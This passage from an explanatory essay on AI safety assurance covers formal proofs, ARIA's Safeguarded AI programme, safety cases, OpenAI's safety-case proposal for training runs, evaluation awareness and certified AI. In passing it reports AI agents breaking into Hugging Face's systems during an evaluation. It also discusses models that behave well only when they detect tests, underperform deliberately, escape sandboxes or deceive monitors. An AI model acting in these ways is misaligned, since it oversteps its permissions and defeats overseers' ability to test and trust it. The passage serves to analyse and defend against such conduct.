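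Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a design doesn't show that a particular machine matches it. A buyer who checks the proof supplied with a DNA synthesiser still doesn't know whether the machine's circuits are the ones in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet knows even less about the system at the other end. Dickson concludes that relying on such proofs would require constant physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that reveals tampering, which would reduce the need for inspection, but it still has to be built.

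### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries with its outputs checked by a "gatekeeper", a verifier that uses a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only with gatekeepers.

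The plan has changed a good deal. ARIA had set aside £18 million to adapt AI models to the gatekeeper workflow, but in 2025 it stopped selecting a team for this because it expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon by default, according to an interview it published (ARIA, 2025). It moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who stays on as an adviser. In the revised statement of the programme's aims, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

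These reasons mostly concern politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that the mathematics failed. It does narrow the scope of the proofs in the near term. The programme now mainly aims to have AI agents produce software and other artefacts with proofs attached, so that people can rely on the product without a guarantee about the agents. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to develop verified tools but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

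The programme still aims to cover controllers like the one for the tank. Ammann lists barrier functions among the certificates the tools should handle. A barrier function is at most zero in the permitted states and positive in the unsafe ones, and its value cannot go from zero or below to positive as the system runs. For the tank, |h − 5| − 4 would work. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a national power grid with neural controllers, so the programme hopes to train a network to produce it and use a small program to check it.

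Ammann also lists the link between a proof and the system it describes as one of the programme's open problems. A regulator who accepts a company's proof needs good reason to think that it applies to the actual product. Ammann and Dickson agree that establishing this is difficult but disagree about the prospects of success.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. A safety case can include proofs, test results, inspections and expert judgement.

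Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to repair its appointment software. The supplier might offer the following case:

- Claim: over a year of use, the agent is acceptably unlikely to leak patients' records.
- Argument: a leak requires the agent both to obtain the records and to send them out.
- First supporting claim: the agent can't open the records database. The evidence is the database's access settings and a week in which hired attackers failed to get in.
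- Second supporting claim: the agent can send data only to two approved addresses. The evidence is the network's configuration and its logs.

A reviewer might ask whether the agent could persuade a nurse to email the records to someone. If so, the safety case fails even though all the evidence is sound, because the argument doesn't cover that route. People have to judge whether the conclusion of a safety case follows from its supporting claims, whereas in a formal proof a checker would confirm this.

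*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides the possible arguments into four types, all of which apply to the hospital's agent.

| Type | Argument about the agent | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't get the records out even if nobody tried to stop it | Better instructions or further training reveal the ability |
| Control | It might be able to, but access limits and monitoring would stop it | Testers find a way around the safeguards |
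| Trustworthiness | It could get around the safeguards but wouldn't | It behaves well only when it appears to be under test |
| Deference | A second AI system, which people have good reason to trust, judges it safe | The second system is wrong or has the same faults |

Arguments from inability are the simplest, but they stop working as systems improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has helped develop worked examples of several types of argument. One is a template for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Another, from 2025, sketches a control argument that a hypothetical agent inside an AI company won't leak sensitive data.

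The evidence for the second comes from an exercise in which testers build models that try to steal the data. The conclusion also assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability to steal, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the exercise. Like those in seL4's trusted base, these are assumptions about the world, and each needs its own evidence.

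### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case traditionally comes before deployment, but an AI system can do damage while its developers are still training or testing it. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposed that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In such a run, one of the most advanced models attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights according to how well each attempt scores.

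OpenAI aspires to bring this documentation up to the standard of a safety case. It acknowledges that making these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises what the documents should cover:

- Alignment: staff and AI agents check the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
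- Containment: several layers of security isolate the model, and attackers on the company's side keep looking for gaps. Records of what agents did must be impossible to alter.
- Monitoring: software watches for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run stops automatically.

Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the people in charge of training have to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish what it finds.

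This puts the burden of proof on the developer and specifies what happens when a claim fails, which many safety promises do not. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure it would be enough but thought full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

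### Bias and missing numbers

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which fatally undermined the work on its safety case. The engineers had missed serious hazards that a more sceptical study could have found.

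OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible answer to this problem, but its author and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI. Auditors would have enough access to check the documents, but how much that helps depends on whether they can publish their objections or stop a run.

Safety cases also often lack any measure of how confident readers should be. Suppose a conclusion requires five claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. Unless she knows how the possible errors are related, she can count on only 75% confidence that all five are true, because the 5% doubts may not overlap. Readers can't see this loss of confidence in a document that describes every claim as "well supported".

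A safety case with numbers can still rest on unjustified assumptions. Multiplying the failure rates of containment and monitoring assumes that the two fail independently, which Butler and Finelli thought unjustified for separately written programs. A model skilled enough to escape its sandbox may also be skilled enough to deceive the monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases with quantitative guarantees, which would at least expose such assumptions, but the figures would still need evidence to support them.

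### Tests that a model can recognise

The usual statistical methods for testing assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model may behave differently, because it can often detect from the wording or setting that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published experiments in which they trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also mentioned in their written reasoning more often that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

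If a model can distinguish tests from real use, test results could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of the cases it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 95% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of all tests. In actual use, if it classifies every case as real, it will misbehave 2% of the time, or 20 times as often. If it correctly classifies every test, no number of clean results will reveal anything about its behaviour outside tests, and the 3/n rule from the section on driverless cars won't apply.

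A model that deceives its testers weakens arguments from trustworthiness the most. Arguments from inability can also fail if the model deliberately does badly on a test of its skills. Control arguments are more resistant because testers make the model attack the safeguards and don't count its good behaviour as evidence. But these arguments still depend on the model showing its full abilities.

Reading a model's reasoning can help detect misconduct, and OpenAI measures how reliably its monitors do this. The method works best when a model writes down its intention to cheat, which it may not do.

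A proof over all inputs doesn't have this weakness. The tank's network must satisfy its condition at every level and price, so the proof holds even if some combinations occur only in tests. This is the strongest argument for the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues want, although nobody can yet produce such a guarantee for a large language model in open-ended use.

### Certified AI

In *Certifiable AI*, the philosopher Jobst Landgrebe (2022) argues that large networks can't be explained and that engineers should stop trying to explain them. He proposes that engineers instead build AI systems as chains of components with written requirements, test them against those requirements and have them certified, as aircraft and medical devices are. In his design, some components can be neural networks, but the last steps must follow fixed rules.

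His example is a program that handles messages to an electricity company. The first components, which may include networks, translate a customer's sentence into logical formulas. A theorem prover then checks whether the formulas imply one of a prepared list of requests, such as cancelling a contract. The list includes synonyms, so "I demand an annulment" and "I request a revocation" lead to the same result. Finally, a set of rules carries out the request, or sends the message to a person if the program couldn't translate it.

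Landgrebe claims that the result is deterministic, testable and reliable even if earlier components are statistical. That is too strong, and he adds that the translations must be correct. The fixed rules ensure only that the company's action follows from the translation. If a network mistranslates a question about cancelling as a request to cancel, the prover will derive valid conclusions from the wrong formula and the customer will lose the contract.

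The rules can be wrong as well. Landgrebe's formulas treat "suspension" as a synonym of "revocation", so a customer who wants to suspend a contract for the summer could find it cancelled. But an engineer can find this mistake by reading one line, correct it and add a test. This is much harder when the same mistake is spread across millions of weights in a network.

Under this standard, the manufacturer has to show that the product meets its written requirements. A failed test would disprove the claim, and a certificate wouldn't cover use outside the stated conditions. Landgrebe accepts that fully statistical models are much more flexible. An electricity company can list the requests it expects, but the buyer of a general-purpose assistant wants help with requests that nobody has listed. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that building formally verified tools instead of generally capable AI would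 produce restricted, uncompetitive products. But a buyer may gladly accept the restriction for a pacemaker or a missile, which are among Landgrebe's examples.
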